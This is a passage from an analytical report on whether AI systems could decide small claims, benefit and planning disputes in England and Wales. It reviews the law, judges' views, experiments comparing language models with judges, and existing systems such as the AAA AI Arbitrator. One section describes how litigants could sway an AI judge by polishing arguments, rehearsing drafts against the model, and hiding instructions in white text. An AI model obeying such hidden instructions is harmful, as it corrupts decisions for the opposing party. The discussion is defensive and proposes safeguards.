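| Replaces the tribunal, with a full human rehearing on request | Probably | Yes |
| Replaces the tribunal only if the man agrees | Probably, if his choice is free and informed | Yes |

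Replacing the official with an AI would change little in law. Since 1998 a statute has allowed a computer to make social security decisions as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament was presumably thinking of calculations, not judgments about a claimant's honesty, so a court might read the power narrowly. The man would still have a human tribunal, where he could tell a judge about the phone call.

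If AI replaced the tribunal and he could appeal only on points of law, the case would closely resemble *Tsfayo*, because it would depend on whether he made the call. The government's best reply would be that the AI system is itself independent and impartial, so a human court doesn't need to correct its decision. Nobody knows whether the Strasbourg court would accept that. The argument would be particularly hard to win if the department seeking the money had also chosen the system. A full human rehearing would avoid the problem.

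Waiver would be simpler here than in the decorator's case. A government department has no Convention rights to give up, so only the man's waiver matters. He would be choosing between an AI decision in minutes and a hearing after perhaps 37 weeks, the recent average for benefit appeals. The department is asking him for money, so he may well be content to wait. A claimant whose only income has stopped would be under far more pressure to accept the AI decision, and the tribunal should not treat the two choices as equally free.

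### Data protection and the need for legislation

The UK loosened its data-protection rules on automated decisions in early 2026. Until then, article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal or similarly significant effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this right with rules that generally let organisations make such decisions, provided they inform the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and arrange human intervention on request.

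The conditions are stricter for fully automated decisions that use sensitive information, such as a person's health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. These decisions generally need either the person's explicit consent or a legal basis that serves a substantial public interest. A dispute over an unpaid invoice seldom involves such information, but a carer's benefit file may contain medical details, and a race discrimination claim will involve someone's ethnic origin.

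A decision is "solely" automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that organisations also use it to comply with data-protection law. A judge who approved AI decisions without reading the files would leave them solely automated and would not have done the review needed to comply.

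Complying with these rules would not give an AI system the power to issue a judgment. Vos (2026) said in an August lecture in Sydney, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, that replacing human judges would "incontrovertibly require legislation". He is almost certainly right, because the statutes that set up the county court and the tribunals provide for human judges. The judiciary's policy also keeps decisions with judges, as Scottish Legal News reported.

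If Parliament authorised AI adjudication, no UK court could strike the Act down. Judges would first try to interpret it in a way that fits article 6. If they could not, the higher courts could declare it incompatible with the Convention. The Act would stay in force, and Parliament would decide what to do. A losing party could then bring a case against the UK at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, probably several years after the first AI judgments.

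### Whether machines should judge at all

In his Sydney lecture, Vos argued that the rule of law requires resisting autonomous judicial decisions by machines unless the parties have given fully informed consent. His best argument is that someone who dislikes an official's decision can go to a judge, but has no further recourse after the judge's decision and any appeal. Vos (2025), in *What a difference a year makes*, added that Parliament is unlikely to change the law to correct one ordinary mistake in an award of damages.

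This argument supports having a human at the end of the process more strongly than at the beginning. Vos himself accepts that many people will ask why AI should not make routine decisions if they can be appealed to a human judge. In the same 2025 speech, he noted that AI could assess injury damages in a couple of minutes, while the wait for a hearing might be two years.

He also worried that AI would decide cases using what was known at one moment, so the law might stop developing. Small claims add little to that problem, because county court judgments do not bind other courts. If people used a right to human review, the occasional important case, such as the one about the £85 parking charge, could still reach the higher courts.

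Vos insists on individual consent, yet he thinks people will probably come to accept "machine-enabled resolution of small disputes" because it is cheaper. These positions are in tension because the public could accept AI judges in general while the homeowner refuses one in his own case. If Parliament then imposed AI adjudication on everyone with a claim under £1,000, the scheme would have majority support but not the individual consent Vos considers essential.

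Like Lord Briggs, Vos is worried that judges may end up just signing what AI has decided. If AI gives a judge 1,000 recommended decisions, he argued, pressure of time and money will lead the judge to approve them. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 83 hours, which is more than a week's work, and five minutes is far too short to check disputed facts. Openly allowing AI to decide some cases might be more honest than having a judge sign decisions that no human has considered.

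Lord Reed, president of the Supreme Court, is concerned about public trust. He told students at a panel event that he doubted a parent who lost a dispute over a child would trust the process if AI had made the decision, according to Botsford in *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*. He also said that there was "no mathematical solution" to a question such as how to define "woman", which his court had needed an 87-page judgment to answer.

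Neither example is on Lord Sales's list. The point about mathematics also applies better to older software than to language models, which can discuss competing interpretations at length. Reed's argument about trust is more serious, because it covers small cases too. Far more people will receive a parking claim or sue a builder than will ever visit the Supreme Court, and they may judge the whole legal system by that experience. A bad AI decision could damage their trust, but so could a ten-month wait for a one-hour hearing.

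Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, goes further and says that judging must remain human. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* summarises an article he wrote for The Daily Telegraph in June 2026. He values AI for organising large amounts of evidence, but argues that judges also rely on impressions and on moral and emotional responses, which a machine does not have. He expects losing parties to accept a machine's decision less readily than a human's.

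His argument fits some cases much better than others. A judge may need to understand fear to decide whether a frightened tenant is exaggerating, but not to decide whether a car stayed 20 minutes too long. In a 2018 asylum case, Lord Leggatt, then a judge of the Court of Appeal, warned that a witness's demeanour is an unreliable guide to honesty. If judges misread nervous people, deciding cases without seeing them might make some decisions fairer, though it would also remove the chance to notice that a litigant is confused and ask a simpler question.

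Responsibility may be a better reason to keep human judges. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) considers whether English law should recognise a fully autonomous AI decision in a construction dispute, and argues that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgment. A district judge who rules against the decorator has to explain the decision to her in person, and can face a complaint if he behaves badly. An AI system suffers no consequences for being wrong. Someone could take responsibility for the system as a whole, but that person would not have decided her case.

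Unlike objections about accuracy, the dignity objection does not weaken as AI improves, but its force depends on what is at stake. Few people regard default judgments as an affront to human dignity, even though they are entered without a judge considering who is right. In those cases, however, the defendant has not responded, whereas the homeowner who replies that the paint is peeling is asking for somebody to hear his side.

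## What experiments show about AI as a judge

Lord Sales's proposal assumes that AI could decide some cases well enough to be worth trying. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving language models written cases and comparing their answers with judges' answers. In the clearest of these tests, the best recent models applied a legal rule more reliably than judges did. AI is less dependable when a case could reasonably go either way. Most tests also set out the facts clearly, whereas a small claims judge would first have to work them out.

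### A car accident in Kansas

In an invented American case, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a crash while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law caps such awards at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

Two legal scholars, Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, gave this case to 61 US federal judges in 2017 and 2018. Each judge read one of eight versions. In four, the court was in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other four, it was in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also moved the accident between Kansas and Nebraska, and changed which friend was more sympathetic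 through details such as whether a friend worked as a paramedic or a drug dealer.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same papers to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and ran each version 25 times. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic friend. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of cases although the law required it in 46%.

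The gap of 48 percentage points probably exaggerates GPT-5's advantage. Under South Dakota's test, judges weigh several connections, and Posner and Saran doubt that it always leads to the friends' home state. A judge who chose the other state may have been using discretion that the law allows. Wyoming's rule allows no such discretion. Averaged over the four Wyoming versions, judges followed the law about 77% of the time, compared with 45% in South Dakota, so GPT-5's lead in Wyoming was about 23 points. The judges also had only 50 minutes, and no clerks or colleagues to consult.

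Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but models from earlier in 2025 ranged from 50% to 92%. One of them, GPT-4.1, chose the friends' home state in every run, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the strongest models, but a newer one could at most match their perfect scores on this case.

### Sympathy and justice

An earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a harder case, an appeal against a war crimes conviction. It compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 31 federal judges and 91 law students. Half of the subjects read about a remorseful defendant and the other half about one who mocked the court. Separately, half received a precedent that supported the conviction and the other half one that undermined it.

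The judges favoured the remorseful defendant, although remorse had no legal bearing on the appeal, and the precedent had no measurable effect on them. GPT-4o and the students followed the precedent and showed no measurable response to remorse. When the precedent supported convicting a remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so 40% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, which Posner and Saran tested later, also followed precedent and ignored remorse, though a few other models responded to it.

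Posner and Saran take GPT-4o's likeness to students as a sign that it was the worse judge, because nobody thinks students judge better than professionals. This does not quite follow, because students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm and worse at nearly everything else. The decorator in Leeds would presumably want a judge who ignored the homeowner's charm.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide justly.

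Suppose the homeowner misses the deadline for his defence because he is in hospital, and the decorator gets a default judgment. The court rules let a judge cancel it for a good reason, so an AI system could follow the law and still be fair to him. That would be harder if the rule had no such exception and a human judge would stretch it to help him. People would disagree about whether stretching the rule was mercy or lawlessness, which is why Posner and Saran are unsure whether perfect obedience is a strength. In small claims it probably is, because the sums are low and both sides want a predictable result.

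This evidence does not rule out biases other than sympathy, such as those based on race, sex or nationality. The war crimes experiment changed the defendant's nationality and his remorse together, so their effects cannot be separated. A court could test for bias better by submitting the same claim under different names and counting how often the result changed.

### Asking the same question again

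Early language models could name a different winner when asked the same question twice. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 questions from American appeals on which the judges had split, and asked three models from 2024 each question 20 times in identical words. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 11% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in how the arguments were weighed.

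Newer models are more consistent, at least on easier material. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on written rules for customer support conversations in Korean, asking each question three times. Agreement between the repeated answers ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

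The choice of model mattered more than repetition. In the 36 conversations where a customer described an exception to the rule only indirectly, between 43% and 92% of verdicts stuck to the literal wording, depending on the model. Litigants in person often describe things indirectly. A tenant who writes "he never gave me anything about where the deposit went" may have a good legal point without knowing its name. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested how models interpret the words of legal texts and found that changes in the question can matter as well.

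Courts would want a system that gives the same answer each time, but such a system can also repeat a mistake across cases, as GPT-4.1 did in Wyoming, where it was perfectly consistent and always wrong.

### Ninety-nine disputes with a company

The test closest to small claims used real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Customers complained about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and card charges. Panels of volunteers had already decided these cases through Kleros, an online dispute service. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three people who run or help to run Kleros describe giving AI models 99 of the files and the instructions the human panels had received.

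ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer three times. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 14 times, which was closer to the panels' own record. The researchers then tried the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, which reached the same result as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Ten of the 11 changes went from the customer to the company, so the customers' wins fell from 14 to five.

In one of these disputes, a customer challenged a payment of about $60 on a card dormant since 2022. Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 found for the customer, but Opus 4.8 found for Lemon on the ground that the customer still had to prove the claim, even against a weak defence. A sensible judge could take either view, but it is hard to justify a result that depends on whether a claim is decided before or after a software update.

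The three authors have a stake in the subject. They recommend panels of several models, which resembles what Kleros already does with people. Still, the counts are simple and the data are open for anyone to check. To protect itself, a court could rerun a fixed set of old cases before each model update and publish how many wins moved from one side to the other.

### What counts as the right answer

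Many of these studies score an AI system by how often it agrees with human judges. This measure is reasonable if judges nearly always agree with one another, but they may not in hard cases.

Suppose every small claim can only be won or lost and has a right answer. A judge finds that answer with probability *p*, an AI system finds it with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If the AI system agrees with a judge in 90% of claims, its accuracy therefore depends on how accurate the judges are.

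| Each judge is right | Two judges agree | AI agrees with a judge | AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 91% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 100% |

The AI system and the judge agree on 90% of claims in every row. In the first row the AI system makes about nine times as many mistakes as the judge, while in the last it makes none and the judge is wrong whenever they disagree. To tell which row applies, two judges would have to decide the same claims separately. In practice the AI system has also learned from judges' decisions and may share their mistakes, so agreement can make it look more accurate than it is.

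A second problem is that lopsided results can make agreement look stronger than it is. The two versions of Claude agreed on 89% of the Lemon disputes, but always ruling for Lemon would have matched Opus 4.7 on 86%, because the company nearly always won. On the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two versions score only about 0.37. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5 and three other models to forecast US Supreme Court decisions, and similarly found that the usual measures of accuracy made the models look better than they were.

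Human experts can score just as low. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts rated simulated mediations. On how satisfied the parties would be, the experts' agreement with one another was 0.34 on a similar scale, and the models' agreement with the experts' majority view ranged from 0.23 to 0.36. The experts often disagreed on this question, and the best model did about as well as another expert would have.

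When the dispute is about an amount, an average can help. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases with those of 123 retired judges. All three models came closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves did. If three judges choose six, eight and ten years and the right sentence is ten, they miss by two years on average, and so does a system that always gives eight. If the right sentence is eight, the system does better. A system that gives the average can never do worse than the judges do on average, but if all the judges are too lenient, it will be too lenient as well. Small claims raise the same kind of question, such as how much to deduct from £900 for peeling paint.

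A court service could measure all this fairly cheaply by giving the papers from 200 finished small claims to the AI system and to two district judges who have not seen them. If the system agreed with one of the judges 90% of the time, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The claims on which the two judges disagreed would be the most interesting to read.

### What the test files leave out

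In the car accident case, an earlier judge had written up the facts before falling ill. In the war crimes appeal, the two sides had agreed a statement of facts. The models therefore had to apply the law to settled facts, whereas most of the work in the decorator's case is deciding which account to believe.

Invented cases let Posner and Saran change one detail at a time, know which answer the law required, and rule out the possibility that the model had read the judgment during its training. Real small claims offer none of these advantages. The experiments therefore measure most precisely the part of judging that small claims need least.

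An AI system that decides only on what is in the file may reward a party for leaving things out. In the dispute over the dormant card, Lemon was the side likely to have records of how the payment was authorised, and a district judge can tell a company to send such records. Researchers could test an AI system by removing the decisive document, such as the text message about damp plaster, from cases that courts have already decided, and counting how often the system asks for it.

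The absence of witnesses matters mainly because they can add information, and less because a judge can't see how they look. Judges may be worse at spotting liars than they think, but they can ask the homeowner when he first saw the paint peel, and then why he paid for a second room a week later. An AI system could also ask follow-up questions, in writing or by voice, but a test in which it reads a finished file and picks a winner doesn't measure whether it asks good ones.

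### Filings written for an AI reader

Someone who knows that an AI system will decide a case can tailor their arguments to it. Suttle and Lillis studied how much this could matter in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). They took 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models wrote 1,200 arguments in total, covering both sides of each case. The researchers gave the facts and one argument from each side to 20 versions of an AI judge, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

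Each advocate argued for either side at random, so each would have won about half the time if the quality of the writing made no difference. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of cases, depending on the judge. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won between 63% and over 90% of cases. The large commercial models did better than most as judges, but the best advocate still beat the worst in 66% to 79% of the cases they decided.

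The strongest advocate was GPT-5.1, and the weakest was usually GPT-4o, which is about a year and a half older. In a close case, a homeowner with a newer chatbot could have a real advantage over a decorator with an old one. Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose hard cases, and they expect a competent judge to get an easy case right whoever argues it. Good barristers also win cases that bad ones would lose. The experiment tested only AI judges, so it doesn't show whether a human would have been harder to sway.

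It is not necessarily bad for a judge to respond to a better argument, since the advocate may have improved the decision by finding a point that the judge would have missed. But an advocate may also win by putting the same point more smoothly, which does not improve the decision. To separate these effects, Suttle and Lillis gave some of the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. The summary helped a little, most of all with the weaker advocate, so legal content has some effect. But the differences between advocates hardly shrank when all of them had the summary, which suggests that presentation matters a good deal.

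The order of the arguments also affected the outcome, although it has no bearing on the merits of a case. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest rate, and 58% with a small version of GPT-5, the highest. Some of Gemini's 11% may be ordinary variation between runs. A court could deal with this by running every case in both orders and sending it to a human judge whenever the winner changed.

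Rehearsal is harder to prevent. The advocates in the experiment did not try out their arguments on the judges first. A real litigant could feed 50 drafts to the same model that the court uses and file the one that wins most often, which nobody can do with a district judge. Keeping one version of the system in use and publishing its instructions would make it more independent of the ministry, but also easier to rehearse against. A court could screen for the crudest form of tailoring, an instruction to the AI hidden in white text on a white page, but a rehearsed draft looks like any other good document.

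One partial remedy is to stop litigants from writing arguments. The court could ask both sides the same short questions and accept only their answers and original documents. This would also shorten the file, whether a human or an AI decides the case.

### Whether people think it is fair

Lord Reed and Lord Sumption both expect people to distrust a machine's decision, and they are partly right. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants read about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. A human made some of the decisions, an algorithm made others, and in a third group a human considered an algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision.

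Participants thought the algorithm's decisions were less fair than the human's. The gap closed when a human had the final say, even if that human barely checked the recommendation. It closed fully among white participants and among conservatives, but only partly among black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token human check makes a flawed system look legitimate.

Vos fears that a judge with 1,000 recommended decisions will simply approve them. These experiments suggest that most people would be content with that, so public opinion probably wouldn't make judges review the decisions carefully. A court would have to measure the quality of review directly, for instance by including decisions with known mistakes and counting how many the judge caught.

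In experiments published in 2022, three of the same researchers also found that people saw an AI judge as fairer if it gave the litigant a hearing and if its reasoning was easier to interpret. A right of appeal may narrow the gap too, but the results for a human who signs every decision do not establish that, because on appeal a human looks at the case only if the loser asks.

*The Rule of Law or Robots* reports a national survey in Kenya in which people thought it no less legitimate for a judge to rely on legal research from a computer than from a human assistant.

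The people in these studies were judging someone else's case from a description. Someone who has just lost £900 may take the decision less calmly. On the other hand, the choice between a human and a machine leaves out how long people wait for a human judge. A more useful survey in England would offer people with a live claim a choice between an AI decision next week and a district judge in ten months, then ask the losers again afterwards.

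### Parking charges, invoices, benefits and planning

The evidence best supports trying AI on disputes that depend on a clear rule and a few reliable documents, as private parking charges often do. If the photographs show that a car stayed 40 minutes too long and nobody disputes the signs, GPT-5's record in Wyoming is a fair reason to expect a correct decision. The Lemon disputes are a reason for caution even here, because they also set individuals against a company that held most of the records. Before using an AI system on parking claims, a court should check whether drivers win as often with it as they do before judges on the same papers.

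The decorator's claim is less suited to a decision on documents alone because the two sides disagree about what happened, the important message is easy to overlook, and each side can polish a statement with a chatbot. Posner and Saran themselves can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes by mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results, which is close to Lord Sales's model. The dispute about damp plaster is low-stakes, but deciding it isn't a matter of applying mechanical rules.

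Benefit decisions involve both applying rules and deciding whom to believe. AI should be good at checking whether a carer's wages went over the earnings limit, which is mostly a matter of applying rules to payslips. But to decide whether he phoned the department in March, it would have to decide whether to believe him. The department normally has to prove that it can recover the money, so a strict approach to proof, like that of Opus 4.8, could help him. A system that treated a missing record of the call as proof that he never made it would hurt him. Researchers could find out which happens by testing the system on old appeals in which a tribunal believed the claimant.

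The experiments offer much less support for using AI in planning cases. An inspector has to weigh policies, neighbours and the look of a street, and two good inspectors may disagree. Katz and Zamir's models did worst when a decision called for balance. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), the nearest test of a specialist tribunal, tested several models on the entrance exam for the Polish body that hears public procurement appeals. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88% on knowledge questions when it could look up legal texts, but on the written judgment the models' legal reasoning was less than 40% accurate on average. GPT-4.1 also got every Wyoming case wrong, so the exam is a poor guide to what current models can do.

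This raises a difficulty for Lord Sales's list, because human-rights law accepts the lightest review in planning, where the argument that AI is competent is weakest. It would be more reasonable to start a pilot with parking claims that have clear photographs.

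## Where AI already decides disputes or assists judges

The working system closest to Lord Sales's proposal is an American arbitration service in which AI analyses a dispute and drafts the decision. A human arbitrator still has to sign the decision, so formally the AI only assists. According to official statements, humans decide cases in Estonia and China, although news stories have described robot judges in both countries.

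### The AI arbitrator

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AAA trained the system on over 1,500 arbitrators' decisions from its construction cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). It has since opened the system to commercial disputes.

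Suppose a roofing firm says that a builder owes it $30,000, and the builder replies that the roof leaks. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page *AI Arbitrator* set out what happens next:

1. The roofer files a short account of the dispute online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.
2. The builder has ten working days to agree to the process. If he refuses, the roofer gets the fee back, and the case goes to an ordinary AAA arbitration if the two had already agreed to one.
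3. The roofer sends in evidence and arguments, the builder answers, and the roofer can reply. Each has ten working days. The AI system summarises what they send, and they can correct the summaries.
4. The system produces a timeline, a summary of each side's position and a list of the main issues. Both sides can comment.
5. The human arbitrator edits the system's summaries of the issues and gives feedback on its analysis of them. The system then drafts an award with brief reasons.
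6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it, normally within five working days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

Under the AAA's rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI system, but its web page describes AI mainly as "an analytical and summarizing tool". The rules are more accurate, because a draft that names a winner and a sum is effectively an unsigned decision. This is very close to the arrangement Lord Briggs imagined, in which a judge reviews a judgment that AI has written.

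The human arbitrator can change the result, but outsiders can't tell how often that happens. The parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft award. The roofer and the builder would receive the same document whether the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it or agreed with it after two days' work.

The AI system also chooses the human arbitrator from the AAA's list, but either side can object on grounds such as bias, and the AAA then replaces the arbitrator. A court that copied the scheme would still do better to pick reviewers at random, so that nobody would suspect that the system was selecting people who tended to approve its drafts.

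### What the losing party can do

The losing side has ten working days to ask for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors only. The arbitrator cannot reconsider who should have won. American courts will enforce the award, and federal law lets them cancel it only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor, doubted that a fabricated citation would be enough by itself to cancel an award, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

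This gives the loser much less protection than the human court does in Lord Sales's model for planning and welfare decisions. The AAA relies on consent instead, which is easier to defend when both parties are businesses. Vos saw "seemingly no reason of principle" to stop competent commercial parties agreeing to such a process, according to Legal Futures' *Vos*. Cautious parties can also agree at the start that the award will only be advisory.

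Courts have said little so far about how much of a decision an arbitrator can leave to AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute with a video game company. That was in 2024, before the AI Arbitrator existed. Bloomberg Government reported that a federal court in California dismissed the challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, partly because too little money was at stake. The court therefore never ruled on the use of ChatGPT.

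A Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance if the award contained no obvious mistakes such as invented cases. A party to an AAA case would have this problem because the draft award is confidential. The AAA could help by keeping each draft and letting a court compare it with the signed version.

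In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators delegating their decisions to generative AI. Such a ban might conflict with the 1925 federal arbitration law, which generally requires courts to enforce what the parties agreed. It is also unclear whether an award with no human signature would count as arbitration under that law.

### Speed, cost and uptake

The AAA advertises cost savings of 35–45% and decisions that arrive 20–25% sooner. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the AAA published almost the same ones three weeks before launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, and attributed them to "early testing". The AAA's current page attributes them to "early results" but does not give the number of cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced an award as of March 2026, so the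 original figures cannot have come from completed cases.

The AAA has also said that a case which normally takes 60–75 days would take 30–45, a saving of 40–50% and about twice the one it advertises. Akin's *International Arbitration* describes the shorter time as a projection. Under the AAA's rules, a case without a counterclaim could take nine weeks if everyone used the time allowed, plus the time for the parties to comment on the summaries. A decision within 45 days therefore depends on the parties filing early. The arbitrator's last stage takes only one of the nine weeks, so even an instant decision could not save much more than a week.

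Both sides have to agree to use the system, which Quinn Emanuel give as one reason for the slow start. The builder with the leaking roof and the homeowner in Leeds both gain from delay, so they have a reason to refuse. Cost is another obstacle for small claims. The $2,500 fee is roughly £1,900, about twice the decorator's invoice. Pursuing that invoice as a small claim would cost her £155 in court fees up to the hearing.

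The AAA has tried to win people over with a Resolution Simulator, launched in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026). One party to a construction dispute submits its documents and receives a simulated decision, based on the same reasoning and analysis that the AI Arbitrator uses. This could help people settle, because a roofer who learns he would probably lose may accept less. He could also use it to rehearse his submission before filing it in the real case.

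A working system can in time produce good figures on speed, cost and how many people choose it, but it is harder to tell whether its decisions are right. Losers might rarely challenge decisions because they are satisfied, or only because they have almost no grounds to. The cases may also be unusually easy, because both sides have to consent and neither needs a witness.

The AAA could learn much more by giving each of 100 finished cases to a second arbitrator who has not seen the AI system's draft. Suppose the original arbitrators kept the draft's result in 95 cases, but the second arbitrators reached that result in only 80. The draft may have swayed the original arbitrator in about 15 cases. The comparison would test whether the original arbitrators did more than approve the draft, though it would not prove who was right in those 15 cases.

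### Sixty million disputes on eBay

Vos has cited the 60 million disputes a year that eBay's online system handles. That figure has circulated for more than a decade, and it is the number of disputes, not the number decided by software. A buyer who receives the wrong item complains through the website, and the seller can offer a refund, a replacement or an explanation. If they cannot agree, the buyer can ask eBay to decide.

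Colin Rule, who used to run the system, has said that about 90% of the disputes ended without help from eBay's staff. That would be 54 million a year, but it includes cases that the buyer and seller settled themselves, as well as any that software closed under a fixed rule. The number that software decided is unknown and could be a small part of the total. The figure is therefore better evidence that a well-designed website helps people settle than that people will accept a machine as a judge.

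eBay also has advantages that a court lacks. It has the tracking data for many parcels and can refund the buyer directly, so the winner does not have to send bailiffs. Sellers accept its procedure as a condition of using the site. A buyer who loses can still go to court, though few would do so over a coat.

The EU's experience suggests how much that last condition matters. From 2016 it ran a website where consumers could complain about online shops, but a shop usually had to agree before an independent body could deal with the dispute. Only about 200 cases a year reached such a body, and the EU closed the site in July 2025. If Lord Sales's experiment required both sides to consent after a dispute had begun, it would probably attract few cases, at least in money disputes between strangers.

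### Robot judges abroad

In 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia was designing a robot judge for claims of less than €7,000. People still cite the story, but in 2022 Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied that it was developing an AI system to replace judges, and said it was looking at ways to automate procedural steps. China's internet courts demonstrated animated AI judges around 2019, but in December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told Chinese courts that AI must not decide cases in place of a judge.

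Germany has automated one kind of small claim for decades, without modern AI. A creditor fills in a form, and a court computer checks that it is complete and issues an order to pay. Nobody examines whether the debt is real. The debtor has two weeks to object, and if they do, either side can ask for a judge to hear the dispute. This resembles a default judgment in England, except that the order comes before the debtor can respond. It works because most debtors don't dispute the claim, so it would not help the decorator once the homeowner had complained about the paint.

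German courts have also tried using AI to help with large numbers of small claims. Frankfurt's local court receives thousands of cases a year from passengers whose flights were late or cancelled. Companies that specialise in such claims prepare many of them in bulk. The court tested a system called Frauke, which picks out details such as the flight and the length of the delay and suggests standard paragraphs for the judgment. A judge still decides each case. Flight claims suit this kind of help because most raise the same few questions, as private parking claims do in England.

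The Canadian province of British Columbia requires most claims of up to CA$5,000 (about £2,700) to go to its online Civil Resolution Tribunal. Claimants begin with a free questionnaire, in which software follows fixed rules to explain their options and offers template letters. The tribunal then encourages both sides to negotiate. If they can't settle, a human tribunal member decides, usually from written evidence and arguments. The software mainly helps before this stage, so the province gets many of the benefits of an online court without replacing its judges.

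| System | Who decides | On what material | Consent | If you lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA's AI Arbitrator | Human, from an AI draft | Documents | Both sides | Narrow court challenge |
| eBay | The parties, or eBay | Messages, photographs, tracking data | Part of eBay's terms | Appeal to eBay, or go to court |
| German payment order | Nobody, unless the debtor objects | The creditor's form | Not needed | Object within two weeks |
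| British Columbia's tribunal | Human tribunal member | Mostly documents | Not needed | Ask a court to review the decision |

None of these is a public court in which AI decides a contested claim. Under draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, people must always have effective access to a human judge. This would allow Lord Sales's model if the human court could correct a wrong decision, but the wording does not specify how full the court's review must be.

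### The position in England and Wales

About six weeks before Lord Sales's talk was reported, the judiciary of England and Wales ruled out letting AI decide cases, which he would later suggest trying for simple ones. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, says that courts will adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have no access to the web. According to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026), pilots have covered tasks such as transcription, summaries and chronologies.

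The statement also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. This is a sensible safeguard, but it limits how much time AI can save. A judge has to read all sixty text messages to be sure that a summary has not left out the one about damp plaster, and has to listen to the whole recording to check a transcript. Judges will save time mainly where they can check the output faster than they could produce it, as with a list of dates with page references.

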